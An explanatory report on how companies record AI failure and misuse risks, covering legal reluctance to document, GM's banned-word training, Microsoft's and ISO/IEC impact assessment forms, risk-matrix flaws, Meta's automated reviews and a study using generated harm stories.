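# Recording catastrophic and misuse risks in corporate AI impact assessments

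## What an AI impact assessment is and why companies hesitate to write risks down

An AI impact assessment is a documented study of how an AI system could affect people and society, including through failure and misuse. Organisations already write such studies about the environment, privacy and human rights. In May 2025 the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which set worldwide technical standards, published guidance on AI impact assessments, ISO/IEC's *AI system impact assessment* (2025).

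An assessment is useful only if someone finds the risk and writes it down in words a manager will understand. Companies can fail at either step. A team may have nothing to record because it never asked how its product could hurt someone, or it may know the answer but leave it out or word it so mildly that nobody acts.

### What goes into an assessment

An assessment usually begins with a description of the system's purpose, data and model, and where people will use it. The writers then list the people it could affect, how it could benefit or harm them, how it could fail, how people could misuse it, and what measures the company will take. Microsoft's impact assessment form and the ISO standard arrange these topics differently.

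In the final draft of its standard, ISO/IEC advised organisations to assign responsibility for impact assessments according to experience and access to information, and to draw on research staff, marketing, security, lawyers and labour representatives. Much of the writing tends to fall to the people building the system, who know it best but also have a launch date to meet. ISO/IEC left the timing to each organisation, but expected documentation at design, redesign, deployment and evaluation, and a review before any change in the system's use, data or surroundings. A company may first run a short assessment to decide which systems are risky enough for a full one.

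A risk assessment is narrower. It estimates how likely and how severe particular harms are, and the company uses it to decide what to do about them. According to the British trade association techUK, impact assessments are meant to identify foreseeable effects, and risk assessments to set strategies for reducing them. The two also tend to differ in whose losses they count. An impact assessment covers effects on people outside the company, while a corporate risk assessment may count only the lawsuits and lost sales that those effects could cause, unless someone includes the impact assessment's findings.

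A recipe assistant on a phone can illustrate the remaining terms. The user photographs the contents of their fridge, and the assistant suggests dinner.

- Intended use is the use for which the company designed the system, here cooking with food from the fridge.
- Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the maker did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. Someone will photograph a mushroom from the woods and ask whether it is safe to eat.
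- A failure mode is a specific way in which the system can stop working as intended. The assistant might misread a label and suggest a sauce containing peanuts to a user who has entered a peanut allergy.
- Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The company adds an allergen check and blocks questions about wild mushrooms, and a few errors still get through.

The definition of misuse comes from general product safety, and ISO/IEC tied it to the predictable behaviour of "intended users". It fits careless users better than criminals. This matters for catastrophic risk, which is the risk of mass death or injury or very large economic damage. Some of the worst uses of a general-purpose model would come from people the maker never wanted as customers, and a team that reads the definition literally could fill in the misuse box conscientiously without considering them.

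### Reluctance that comes from company culture

Much of the resistance comes from pressure to meet launch deadlines rather than from legal concerns. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI with earlier technological disasters, describes how incentives shift effort from assessing a product's risks to expanding what it can do, because staff often see risk assessment as a source of cost and delay.

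Research on practitioners supports this. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI for a living. In studies from 2018 to 2022, written records of responsible-AI work were often missing, largely because organisations saw little importance in them and gave staff little reason to keep them. Later studies found that record-keeping had become more routine, and some companies had made it part of employees' performance targets. Staff still struggled to keep documents current as models changed quickly, and some feared that the work was turning into box-ticking. Most of this evidence comes from interviews, and the studies most often examined fairness testing, explainability and documentation, so it is a better guide to how teams treat paperwork than to how they treat catastrophic risk.

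Too much confidence in a product also stops people from looking for its risks. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes how operators and regulators of the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine behind several deaths and injuries in the 1980s, were so confident in the safety of its design that they discounted the incidents reported to them. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025; RAI means responsible AI), a data scientist who was asked about possible concerns immediately said the project had none.

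A company may also hesitate to record a risk because it believes the risk lies in someone else's product. The company behind the recipe assistant probably rents its language model from another firm. It can regard dangerous answers as the model maker's responsibility, while the model maker can say that it has no control over what people build. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews by Widder and Nafus (2023), who found that engineers took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment. The pattern seems to extend to the top of large firms. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compared the AI risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge with experts' judgements of who should deal with each one, and found no apparent relationship between the two.

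Concern for reputation can also discourage companies from writing risks down. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) scored published evaluations of AI models on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental cost, from 0 to 3 for detail. Developers' reports on their own models averaged 0.77, while outside evaluators' reports averaged 2.64. One developer said of environmental harm that companies did not want to look bad, "so they just don't report anything." The researchers interviewed only ten people, and a company that publishes nothing may still have studied the harm internally. Still, the interviewee was describing a choice not to report, made by people who could have measured the harm.

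### Reluctance that comes from the courts

Suppose a user with a peanut allergy dies after following one of the assistant's recipes, and the family sues in the United States. The usual claim would be negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The claim can cover only the kinds of harm that a reasonable company in the same position could have anticipated, a limit called foreseeability. Under the "knew or should have known" standard, the family can win by proving either that the company knew of the danger or that reasonable care would have revealed it. Wilful blindness is a harsher finding that the company strongly suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it, which courts can treat as knowledge.

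Plaintiffs are now making such arguments against AI companies. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, they are presenting generative AI as a consumer product whose design and warnings create foreseeable risks.

The family's evidence would come largely from discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. An impact assessment that mentions misread labels would be among the first documents they would seek. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential requests for legal advice, and the advice itself, from being used as evidence. It does not cover the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer into an engineer's email does not make the email privileged. The privilege also lapses if a client uses the advice to further a crime or fraud, a rule at issue in the court dispute over Meta's edited research on teenagers.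 A separate protection, called work product, covers material that a party prepares in anticipation of litigation, so it will rarely apply to a form that every team completes before every launch.

Lawyers fear punitive damages most. Juries award these payments on top of compensation to punish reckless or malicious conduct. A document showing that the company knew of a danger and carried on is about the best evidence a plaintiff can have. MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* gives the standard example, the uproar over the revelation that Ford had weighed costs against benefits and decided against an eleven-dollar safety change to each Pinto car.

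An experiment suggests that the fear is reasonable, because jurors can punish a company even for a careful risk analysis. *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) presented car-accident cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service and varied whether the company had analysed the risk beforehand. Punitive awards were more frequent when the company had systematically weighed risk against cost. Companies that placed a higher value on a human life in their calculations, as government agencies do, fared worse still. Viscusi argued that liability should depend on the decision a company made, and that having done the analysis should not count as recklessness. The cases and juries were hypothetical and the study is about 25 years old, so its results are not a forecast for an AI trial.

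Lawyers warn companies that their written records could be used against them. Cox (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking*, told in-house counsel that their organisations might be "quietly manufacturing a new category of discoverable records" through everyday use of AI tools. The law firm Cooley, in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026), pointed out that the records required by new AI statutes will give others more paperwork to compare with a company's public claims. Staff learn to be cautious too. In a comment on *The 6D effect*, a forum post urging AI employees to put dangers in writing, one engineer recalled proposing by email to break a website's terms of service. The company's lawyers asked the engineer to keep the idea off discoverable channels because proving oneself right in court costs money, but did not say the idea was wrong.

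Keeping no record is also risky. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Documentation Paradox* (2026), by the bank lawyer Patrick Meson, lists how a company's legal protection now depends on records. Directors accused of poor oversight defend themselves with minutes and reports. A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers a safe harbour to companies that can show they followed a recognised AI risk framework. A party that destroys evidence it had a duty to keep faces penalties, and Google was sanctioned for letting messages delete automatically. Meson advises companies to decide beforehand which records they will stand behind, and he rejects simply documenting less.

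### The General Motors word list

General Motors (GM) went beyond warning its staff about records and taught them which words to leave out. In 2014 the company recalled about 2.2 million cars in the United States because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position, cutting the engine's power and in some crashes disabling the airbags. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) reports a toll of 124 deaths and 275 injuries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, settled with GM in a *Consent Order* (2014) that includes slides from a January 2008 GM training session.

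The slides told engineers to write without "judgmental adjectives and speculation" and listed words to avoid. Some were lurid, such as "apocalyptic" and "rolling sarcophagus", but others were ordinary words in safety work, such as "defect", "dangerous", "failure", "serious", "problem" and "safety related". Engineers were to write "issue", "condition" or "matter" instead of "problem". They were to replace "safety" with "has potential safety implications" and "defective" with "does not perform to design".

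Some of the advice was good. An engineer learns more from a note that the wipers ran for three or four seconds and then stopped for seven or eight minutes than from "scary for the customer", and the slides also told staff to make sure risks were "addressed and closed out". But the trainers listed "This is a safety and security issue" among comments that do not help solve problems. They also showed damaging memos from Ford and DaimlerChrysler and asked staff to imagine their own words in a newspaper.

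The banned words had legal weight. A US car maker must notify the regulator within five working days of determining that a defect is safety related, so an engineer who writes "defect" and "safety related" is using the terms that trigger this deadline. The slides do not give this as a reason for the list. David Friedman, then the regulator's acting head, objected at the *GM Consent Order Press Conference* (2014) that engineers and investigators need such words to tell their superiors that they suspect a problem.

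How much harm the list did is hard to judge. The session was for engineers working on interior trim, and its case studies dealt with headliners and floor mats rather than ignition switches. GM had also been avoiding certain words since before the slides were made. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), drawing on the inquiry that the lawyer Anton Valukas led for GM, described an earlier bulletin to dealers from which the company had left out "stall" because it was a "hot" word. In those same years GM's committees had not worked out that the faulty switches were disabling the airbags, and the guarded wording gave readers of the bulletin one clue fewer. According to another passage of the Valukas report, quoted in Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, a number of employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed that GM's lawyers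 did not want any. Valukas treated that belief as something of an urban myth, but those employees still acted on it.

None of this protected GM. Friedman could still quote a September 2012 email in which a GM engineer explained the fault plainly. GM admitted that it had failed to notify the regulator in time and paid the maximum penalty of $35 million. The U.S. Department of Justice later charged the company with wire fraud and with concealing the defect from its regulator, but agreed to defer prosecution. GM's lawyers had not forced a repair even though, according to Insurance Journal (2014), they had been warned that the company could face punitive damages. In the consent order, GM agreed to disavow statements like those in the slides when it trained its staff, and this commitment outlasted the order's three-year term.

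### What silence is worth: an invented example

A hypothetical example shows the financial reasoning behind the lawyers' caution. A company's product has a 2% chance each year of causing a harm that would cost $100 million in compensation. If a record shows that the company knew of the danger and did nothing, a jury adds $200 million in punitive damages. A fix costing $1 million a year would cut the chance of harm to 0.5%. In the last column of the table, the fix costs $5 million instead.

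| What the company does | Expected yearly cost, $1 million fix | Expected yearly cost, $5 million fix |
|---|---|---|
| Does not look, so has no record | 2% × $100m = $2.0m | $2.0m |
| Records the risk and ignores it | 2% × $300m = $6.0m | $6.0m |
| Records the risk and fixes it | $1m + 0.5% × $100m = $1.5m | $5m + $0.5m = $5.5m |

With the cheap fix, the company spends half a million dollars less by looking for the risk and fixing it than by not looking. But when the fix costs $5 million, not looking is by far the cheapest option. Once the risk is written down, the company will pay for the fix, because leaving the risk unaddressed would cost $6.0 million.

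A company can't learn the price of the fix without looking. If the two prices are equally likely, looking costs $3.5 million on average and staying ignorant costs $2.0 million. A company that reasons this way won't look, so it also misses out on the cheap fix that would have saved it money.

Higher damages for ignored warnings do not always make people safer. The $5 million fix lowers expected compensation by only $1.5 million a year. If compensation covers the whole harm, the money would do more good elsewhere, which is Viscusi's complaint about juries. A railway engineer commenting on *The 6D effect* described a small example in which new trains got louder horns after someone noted in an email that drivers could sound the horn below the required volume. The engineer said the change saved no lives and annoyed people near the track. But compensation often falls short of the harm because many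 injured people never sue, and in that case the expensive fix may be worth buying.

This calculation assumes that a company with no written record avoids the $200 million in extra damages, but a court may impose them anyway. An employee who raised the danger aloud can testify about the conversation, and a policy against writing risks down can itself look like concealment. If the company destroyed records it should have kept, a judge may tell the jury to assume their contents were damaging. A court that finds wilful blindness can treat a company that refused to look as if it had known. If there is an even chance that a court imposes the extra damages on a company with no record, not looking has an expected cost of 2% of $200 million, or $4.0 million a year, compared with $3.5 million for looking. The case for silence depends heavily on how often judges and juries impose the damages anyway,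 which few companies can know in advance.

### Where liability runs out

The example also assumes that the company can pay. A company cannot pay more than it is worth, so damages beyond that amount do not deter it further. In *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, Viscusi (1998) noted that punitive damages alone could threaten a firm with insolvency.

The gap is very large for a catastrophe. A second invented company is worth $10 billion, and its system has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm to the world is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million a year. A safety programme costing $50 million a year that halved the risk would spare the public $500 million a year in expected harm but save the company only $5 million. Punitive damages would not change this, because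 compensation alone would take everything the company owns.

Courts are also weakest at judging this kind of risk. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that jury-eligible citizens made especially large errors about accidents with a low probability and a very large loss, although state judges did better. Liability can give a company a fair reason to study misread labels and peanut allergies, but far too little reason to study a disaster whose damages would be many times what the company could pay. A firm that considered only its expected legal bill would reject the $50 million programme.

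## Microsoft's impact assessment form and the ISO standard

Some companies look for risks as a routine part of building a product. Microsoft (2022) published the form it had developed for its own teams, the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template*, which has 17 pages of mostly blank fields. The companion *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (Microsoft, 2022) adds prompts and a worked example about a hospital system that predicts how long patients will stay, so that staff can allocate beds. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook behind both documents, required teams to complete the assessment early, typically while they were still defining the product.

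Microsoft advised teams to aim for a thorough investigation, because the more they document, the more easily reviewers can help. This was close to the opposite of General Motors' advice on writing. GM's trainers had engineers picture their own words in a newspaper so that they would write less. Microsoft uses the same exercise to help teams think of more harms, asking them to imagine "a very negative news story about the system".

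### Uses and stakeholders

The team begins by recording, for each intended use, who will use the system, for what task and where. The guide recommends identifying these uses by listing every possible use, "no matter how outlandish they seem at first", and sorting the list into intended uses, misuses and unsupported uses. An unsupported use is a foreseeable one that the team has not designed or tested for, or that it advises customers to avoid.

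In the hospital example, allocating beds and scheduling nurses are intended uses. Hacking the system to change nurses' shifts is a misuse. The guide classes two other uses as unsupported: an insurer refusing to pay for a stay longer than the system predicted, and staff turning patients away because the system predicts a full ward.

The label affects how much analysis follows. The team must describe how a misuse could hurt each group of people, while the Microsoft template has one box for naming an unsupported use. An insurer cutting off a sick patient would usually do more harm than a nurse with an altered shift, yet it counts as an unsupported use and gets less analysis. The team can still flag it when answering other questions. The hospital team in the example reports all five uses for further review.

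Next the team lists stakeholders, meaning everyone the system could affect, with the benefits and harms for each. Microsoft calls this table one of the most important parts of the assessment and supplies ten prompts for filling it in, including end users, bystanders and regulators. Another prompt is "malicious actors", with hackers as the example. This fills the gap around criminals in the ISO definition of foreseeable misuse. But a team that follows the columns literally will record how the system could benefit or harm a hacker, so the hacker's victims need their own row.

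The guide helps teams identify harms with questions arranged by Microsoft's AI principles, such as fairness, transparency, and reliability and safety. These include whether the system could cause physical or psychological injury, and what would happen to a hospital in an emergency if the system went down. For privacy and security, however, the guide only refers the team to other company policies. The team also ticks boxes for how mature the technology is, how hard the task is, how much control people keep and how unpredictable the setting will be.

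### Failures, misuse and sensitive uses

The third part of the form covers what could go wrong. The team lists uses that law or company policy restricts, unsupported uses, and known limitations. It then describes predictable failures, including false positives and false negatives, and how they would affect stakeholders. The guide gives the example of a system that blocks suspicious websites. A false positive makes a legitimate site lose visitors, and a false negative exposes users to malicious content, which may be worse for children.

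The form has a separate box for misuse, both deliberate and accidental. For the website blocker, the guide's examples are that attackers could learn to evade it, or that site owners could learn to trigger warnings on their competitors' pages. The second example is a good one because the attacker uses the safety feature itself to cause harm, which few teams would think of by listing bugs.

The last question in this part can send the product to specialists outside the team. The team answers yes or no to three triggers for a "sensitive use", and must report any yes to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. The triggers are:

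- a consequential effect on someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as credit, work, housing or healthcare;
- a risk of significant physical or psychological injury to an individual;
- a threat to human rights.

The triggers cover what use or misuse could do, regardless of likelihood, so a team can't avoid review by arguing that an injury is improbable. But they are written around harm to individuals, and large financial losses fit none of them well. The template doesn't require the team to name the worst plausible outcome or estimate how many people it would affect, so a conscientious team could complete every box and still leave out a catastrophe. The guide mentions "scope of impact" once, in a list of things to consider about failures.

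### What the signature covers

At the end of the form, the team lists the harms it has identified in a table with three columns: the harm, the matching goal in Microsoft's Standard, and "initial ideas" for reducing it. The table has no columns for severity, likelihood, the person responsible or a deadline. The guide tells the team to discuss any harm that remains unmitigated and develop a response, but the form has no place to record that someone accepted a residual risk, or why.

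The sign-off also requires little. At minimum, the product manager verifies that the assessment is complete. Each reviewer confirms that the document "benefitted from collaborative work and different expertise within the team", so a reviewer who believes the product is dangerous can still honestly sign. However, Microsoft tells teams to secure any other approvals their part of the company requires before development begins. Teams must also update the assessment at least once a year, when they add an intended use, and before each new release stage.

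The form is therefore better at identifying risks than at holding anyone accountable for them. Identifying risks also depends on people taking the prompts seriously, and data scientists at one company ignored the prompts they were given.

### The process in 2026

The 2022 documents no longer describe everything Microsoft does. Microsoft still offers them, and New Zealand officials used the template to assess GovGPT, a government chatbot, in a document released under the country's Official Information Act. Within Microsoft, much of the work has moved into software. *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) described a workflow tool that put the Standard's requirements in one place.

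By September 2026 the company had rewritten the Standard itself. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), employees now answer a small set of factual questions about a product, and software routes them to the requirements for its level of risk. Factual questions have an advantage over the old boxes because an engineer facing a launch date can more easily persuade himself that a product poses no serious danger than deny that it generates speech. However, the routing works only for dangers that someone anticipated when writing the questions.

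Microsoft still reviews sensitive uses, with much the same triggers. Its undated training course *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* divides the review into three stages: identification, assessment and mitigation. The course describes the case of a customer who wanted face recognition for three purposes. It says an employee submitted the case, and a "Responsible AI Champ", a trained liaison between staff and the central office, gathered the facts and looked for guidance from similar cases. If there is no precedent, or the case needs more expertise, the liaison takes it to a working group of Microsoft's internal ethics committee.

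Microsoft carried out more than 450 sensitive-use reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, almost a quarter of the more than 1,900 it has handled since 2019. More than 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers. The company also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the same period. The two counts may overlap, so dividing one by the other does not give the share of releases that reach sensitive-use review. The counts also don't show how often reviewers delayed, changed or stopped a product, which would be a better measure of whether the reviews matter.

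One published case gives some idea of what a review can find. Before Microsoft released Copilot Health, which answers personal medical questions, staff identified the risk that users would leave out important details, such as a recent long-haul flight when asking about calf pain. The team designed the assistant to ask follow-up questions. Microsoft chose which cases to publish, so this one may not be typical.

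Parts of the new Standard also fill gaps in the old form. Microsoft teams deploying another company's AI application now evaluate, as appropriate, the likelihood and potential impact of the risks they identify. They also document the residual risk and their reasons for going ahead. A separate Frontier Governance Framework covers abilities of Microsoft's most capable models that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. Microsoft published the framework in February 2025 and has since added the loss of human control over an AI system to it.

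### ISO/IEC 42005 and what a company can be certified against

ISO/IEC 42005, the international standard on AI impact assessment, covers similar topics for organisations of any size but leaves more for each organisation to decide. Its clause 6.8, on actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts, has separate parts for benefits and harms and for failures and foreseeable misuse. The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025) shows that the example form at the back also has separate entries for the impact of failure and the impact of misuse.

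According to the contents pages of the published edition, the ISO/IEC standard covers benefits and harms in about three pages, and failures and misuse together in less than one. Page counts are a crude measure, but a company that wants help imagining how a criminal would use its product will find more in Microsoft's guide.

The standard goes further than Microsoft's 2022 template on severity and likelihood. The law firm CMS explains in its paper *ISO/IEC 42005:2025* that an assessment should evaluate the magnitude and likelihood of each impact. Organisations should also set thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, and document what happens when a system crosses one. Their approval procedure should specify who signs off and when someone outside must validate the work. Each organisation chooses who signs off, so a company could follow the advice and still choose a manager whose bonus depends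 on the launch.

ISO/IEC describes ISO/IEC 42005 as guidance, and CMS notes that it does not require certification. Companies can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation runs its AI work. It requires organisations to have a process for assessing how AI systems affect people and society, and to document the results. An annex to ISO/IEC 42005 maps its advice onto ISO/IEC 42001, so a company can use the guidance to meet this requirement.

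A certificate means that an auditor found that the company's management system met the standard, which does not guarantee that the company identified the worst thing its product could do. An auditor can confirm that assessments exist, that the right people approved them and that reviews happened on time, even if the assessments are full of empty phrases. Following a standard also does not settle a company's legal duties, some of which European law now imposes directly. The British edition, previewed by the American standards body ANSI, includes a warning that compliance gives no immunity from legal obligations.

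### Filling in the form for a cloned voice

Suppose a company sells call centres software that clones an employee's voice from a short recording and uses it to answer routine calls. Software like this carries a known risk. Microsoft reports that generative AI has made convincing voices easier to produce, and that criminals use AI to scale up fraud and impersonation.

A hurried team might write under misuse, "Bad actors could use the system for fraud. We will monitor for abuse," and under failure, "Output may sometimes be inaccurate." Both entries are true but too vague to act on. An engineer couldn't tell from them what to build, a manager couldn't tell what to worry about, and a year later no one could check whether the company had kept its promise. The table shows entries that people could use.

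| | Misuse | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Actor or cause | A fraudster with a trial account, opened using a stolen card | On poor phone lines, the synthetic "fifteen" sounds like "fifty" |
| Route | Uploads a finance director's voice from a conference video, then phones the firm's accounts clerk to demand an urgent transfer | A pharmacy's automated line reads out a dose of 15 mg and the patient hears 50 mg |
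| Victim | The clerk's employer, and the director whose voice it is | The patient |
| Severity | $20,000 to $2 million a call; one account can place 200 calls at once | Serious injury or death |
| Safeguard | The speaker must read a random sentence live before the system copies the voice; trial accounts can place one call at a time | The system reads each digit separately and texts the dose to the patient |
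| Residual risk | A fraudster could fake the live sentence with another cloning tool | Patients without mobile phones get no text |
| Owner | Head of account security, by name | Lead speech engineer, by name |
| Date | Before trial accounts open on 1 March | Before the first pharmacy contract, and again after each model update |

Writing out the steps from misuse to harm exposes weak safeguards. In its guide, Microsoft gives a synthetic voice service as an example of a product that people could use to make deepfakes, and proposes a watermark, a signal in the audio marking it as AI-generated. A watermark might help an investigator afterwards, but it would do little for an accounts clerk who has no detector on the phone and thinks the boss is waiting. Once the team has written down that the victim is on the phone, it can see that it must stop the fraudster before the call.

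A team using only the ISO definition of misuse might have overlooked the fraudster and written instead about an employee who clones a colleague's voice as a joke.

The detailed version is evidence of reasonable care if the company fills in the owner and date and does the work. A lawyer may object that it would be worse to read aloud in court, which is true if the company never built the safeguard. The vague version still shows that the company knew about fraud, but not that it did anything useful about it.

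### How a score can bury a catastrophe

A large company will collect far more entries than its managers can read, so it needs a way to rank them. A common tool is the risk matrix, in which staff score each risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, then multiply the two scores. Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template*, a later format for software projects, also rates threats for likelihood, impact and overall risk.

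The voice-cloning product poses two more risks. In the first, someone clones the voice of a bank's chief executive and phones hundreds of thousands of customers in an hour to tell them the bank is failing. Customers rush to withdraw their money, and the losses reach $10 billion. The team puts the chance of this at one in 1,000 each year. In the second, the system misreads payment amounts and the call centre has to refund $100,000. This has about a 50% chance of happening in any year.

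| | False bank warning | Misread payments |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| Loss | $10 billion | $100,000 |
| Severity × likelihood | 5 × 1 | 2 × 4 |
| Matrix score | 5 | 8 |
| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $50,000 |

The refunds rank higher, although the expected loss from the bank run is 200 times as large. This happens because the scales compress enormous ranges into five steps. If the top severity band begins at $100 million, losses of $100 million, $10 billion and $1 trillion all score 5 for severity. If the bottom likelihood band covers everything below 1%, no event in that band can have an overall score above 5, however much damage it would do. If a company sends only risks that score 8 or more to senior management, its executives will never see the rare catastrophic ones.

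Researchers have criticised risk matrices on these grounds for years. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) showed mathematically that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating and rate smaller risks above larger ones. He found that a matrix can lead to decisions worse than choosing at random when severe events are rare and mild ones common. Many of the risks in an AI assessment follow that pattern. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014) reviewed 30 oil and gas papers that promoted the method as best practice. They argued that its arbitrary results come from the structure of the matrix, so better design cannot remove them.

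People still use matrices because they are quick and a busy committee can read one at a glance. They may do little harm when the risks are minor and roughly similar in size. Staff can also easily correct some of the distortion by making each step on both scales stand for a factor of ten, then adding the scores instead of multiplying them. A loss of $10 billion is 10^10 dollars, so it scores 10, and a chance of one in 1,000 subtracts 3, for a total of 7. The $100,000 refund scores 5, and its 50% chance subtracts 0.3, for a total of 4.7. These totals rank the two risks correctly, and the gap of 2.3 corresponds to the factor of 200 between their expected losses. But the $10 billion must be the loss to everyone, not only to the company.

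Better arithmetic can't make the probability estimate trustworthy. There is no record of AI-driven bank runs from which to calculate a probability of one in 1,000, and a team that wants to launch can just as easily write one in 100,000. A separate track for worst cases, which risks enter on severity alone, is therefore the stronger remedy. If a harm could kill many people or cost more than a set sum, someone senior to the product team would examine it regardless of its score. Microsoft's sensitive-use triggers already work without a likelihood estimate, and its frontier framework is a separate track for the most capable models. Both could miss the bank run, since it is mainly a financial harm and a voice-cloning tool need not be a frontier model.

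Such a track has a drawback. An imaginative employee can link almost any product to a global catastrophe, and executives who read many far-fetched scenarios will start to skim them. Requiring a written account of how the product could lead to the harm, as in the fraud entry, would remove many of these scenarios. The bank-run entry meets that requirement because the attacker needs only a public recording and permission to place many calls. It also suggests a simple safeguard, which is to limit how many calls one voice can make in an hour.

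### Meta's automated reviews

Routing software can also replace much of the human review. In May 2025, the NPR journalists Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* that, according to internal documents, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had debated possible harms and had to approve a new feature before its release. Under the plan, the product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements to meet before launch. The team would then confirm itself that it had met them. People would still review some projects, but no longer by default.

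Meta said it aimed to streamline decisions. It told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complicated issues. A reasonable argument for this is that if specialists have settled the same question many times, software can apply their answer consistently and leave them free for harder ones. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at the company, thought AI could help make reviews faster and better if people checked it.

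The documents, however, showed Meta considering automation in areas that hardly seem low-risk, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them on other things, such as how quickly they launch products. In his experience, some self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Another former executive expected more products to launch faster, with less scrutiny and therefore more danger. European users would keep some protection because Meta's Irish headquarters would continue to oversee products and data in the European Union.

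The dispute is about who decides that a case is low-risk. If software decides from the answers to a questionnaire, the most important judgement is made before any specialist has seen the product, and it depends on answers from the people who want to release it. For the cloned voice, a question about synthetic speech would probably lead to human review. But a questionnaire written before anyone had thought of mass calling might not include a question about how many calls one account can place. Human checks on a random sample of the cases that the software passed would show how often risks are missed, and a company could publish that error rate.

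In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, more than 100 of them according to *The New York Times*. *Business Insider* reported that Michel Protti, Meta's head of product privacy and compliance, had told staff that the company was moving from manual reviews to more consistent, automated ones. Protti said the change had made compliance more accurate and reliable. Compliance is the part of the work that software can measure most easily, because it means applying existing rules. The departing reviewers had also been able to notice dangers that Meta had no rule for.

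## A company whose data scientists ignored the forms

Forms and routing software both depend on what product teams choose to write. Nadia Nahar and six colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University spent part of 2023 observing a technology organisation where most teams wrote very little. They explain in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* that they had come to help improve its templates, checklists and audits for responsible AI, but changed their plans when they saw how little staff used the existing ones.

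Between April and November, the researchers sat in on eight project meetings and three meetings of the governance team, which ran the organisation's AI risk procedures. They also watched four working sessions between a governance specialist and a data scientist, interviewed five employees and spoke informally with developers. The observation totalled roughly 22 hours. The organisation did not allow recordings, so the findings rest on the researchers' notes and their interpretation of them.

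### How staff treated the paperwork

The governance team had written templates, workflows and training modules, and its members coached data scientists through them. Yet one data scientist filling in a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation and dealt only with tracing data sources, which helped with her immediate task. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if they were compulsory. In the project meetings that included the governance team, responsible AI came up once, in passing.

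Another team filled in its templates after the fact, only to show clients that it had complied. This is the most worrying case for anyone who later relies on the forms, because a form looks much the same whether the team wrote it before or after making its decisions.

Staff often couldn't see why the exercise mattered for their work. They regarded it as extra paperwork and treated the risks as minor compared with client deadlines. Some were sure that their project raised no concerns. The researchers suspect that news coverage had taught people to equate responsible AI with race and gender, so staff assumed that projects involving neither were exempt and didn't consider privacy or safety. A participant in their later experiment reasoned this way, calling racial bias in predicting reoffending "the cliché example" and saying it had nothing to do with generating code.

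The reasons the researchers report do not include fear of lawsuits. These employees had not looked for risks, and they do not seem to have been hiding any they knew about.

Nahar and colleagues call such employees non-champions, meaning people who must deal with AI risk procedures but have no prior commitment to them. Earlier research mostly studied champions, who already care about the subject and are more likely to volunteer for a study of it, but a form that works well for them can fail with non-champions.

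### Stories about the employee's own product

The remedy draws on a theory from adult education that people revise established beliefs when an experience unsettles them. Famous scandals no longer unsettled these staff, so the researchers had a language model write short stories in which the employee's own system hurts somebody. They called these "sticky stories", after *Made to Stick*, a business book about memorable ideas.

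A sticky story should describe particular people and events and involve severe harm. It should also surprise readers and be relevant to their own work. Together, the stories should cover different victims and kinds of harm. In the paper's opening example, an AI maintenance system learns that hardly anyone uses one of a building's lifts and starts putting off its repairs. It is the accessibility lift, and David, the one employee who needs it, is trapped inside for hours during the annual shareholder meeting.

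A single request to a language model tended to produce generic plots, so the researchers built a longer process:

1. The employee describes the system, its purpose and a typical use.
2. The model lists people the system could affect, including ones a team would probably overlook. For a film recommender, these might be producers whose income depends on which films it shows.
3. It drafts a story for each combination of a type of harm and an affected person, then rewrites the drafts to be less predictable.
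4. The software groups similar stories and samples from the smallest groups, where the unusual ones are likely to be.
5. One model adds detail and raises the stakes while another checks the result. A model then picks the two most severe stories.

For the voice-cloning product from the previous section, an ordinary story might say that customers with strong accents receive poorer service. A sticky one might be about Denise, who has left the call centre but whose cloned voice is still used there. A debt collector becomes a client, and Denise's mother, who has dementia, gets a call in her daughter's voice asking for a card number. She reads it out four times in one week. The story is invented, but it raises the question of whether the company deletes a voice when its owner leaves, which the team can settle that afternoon.

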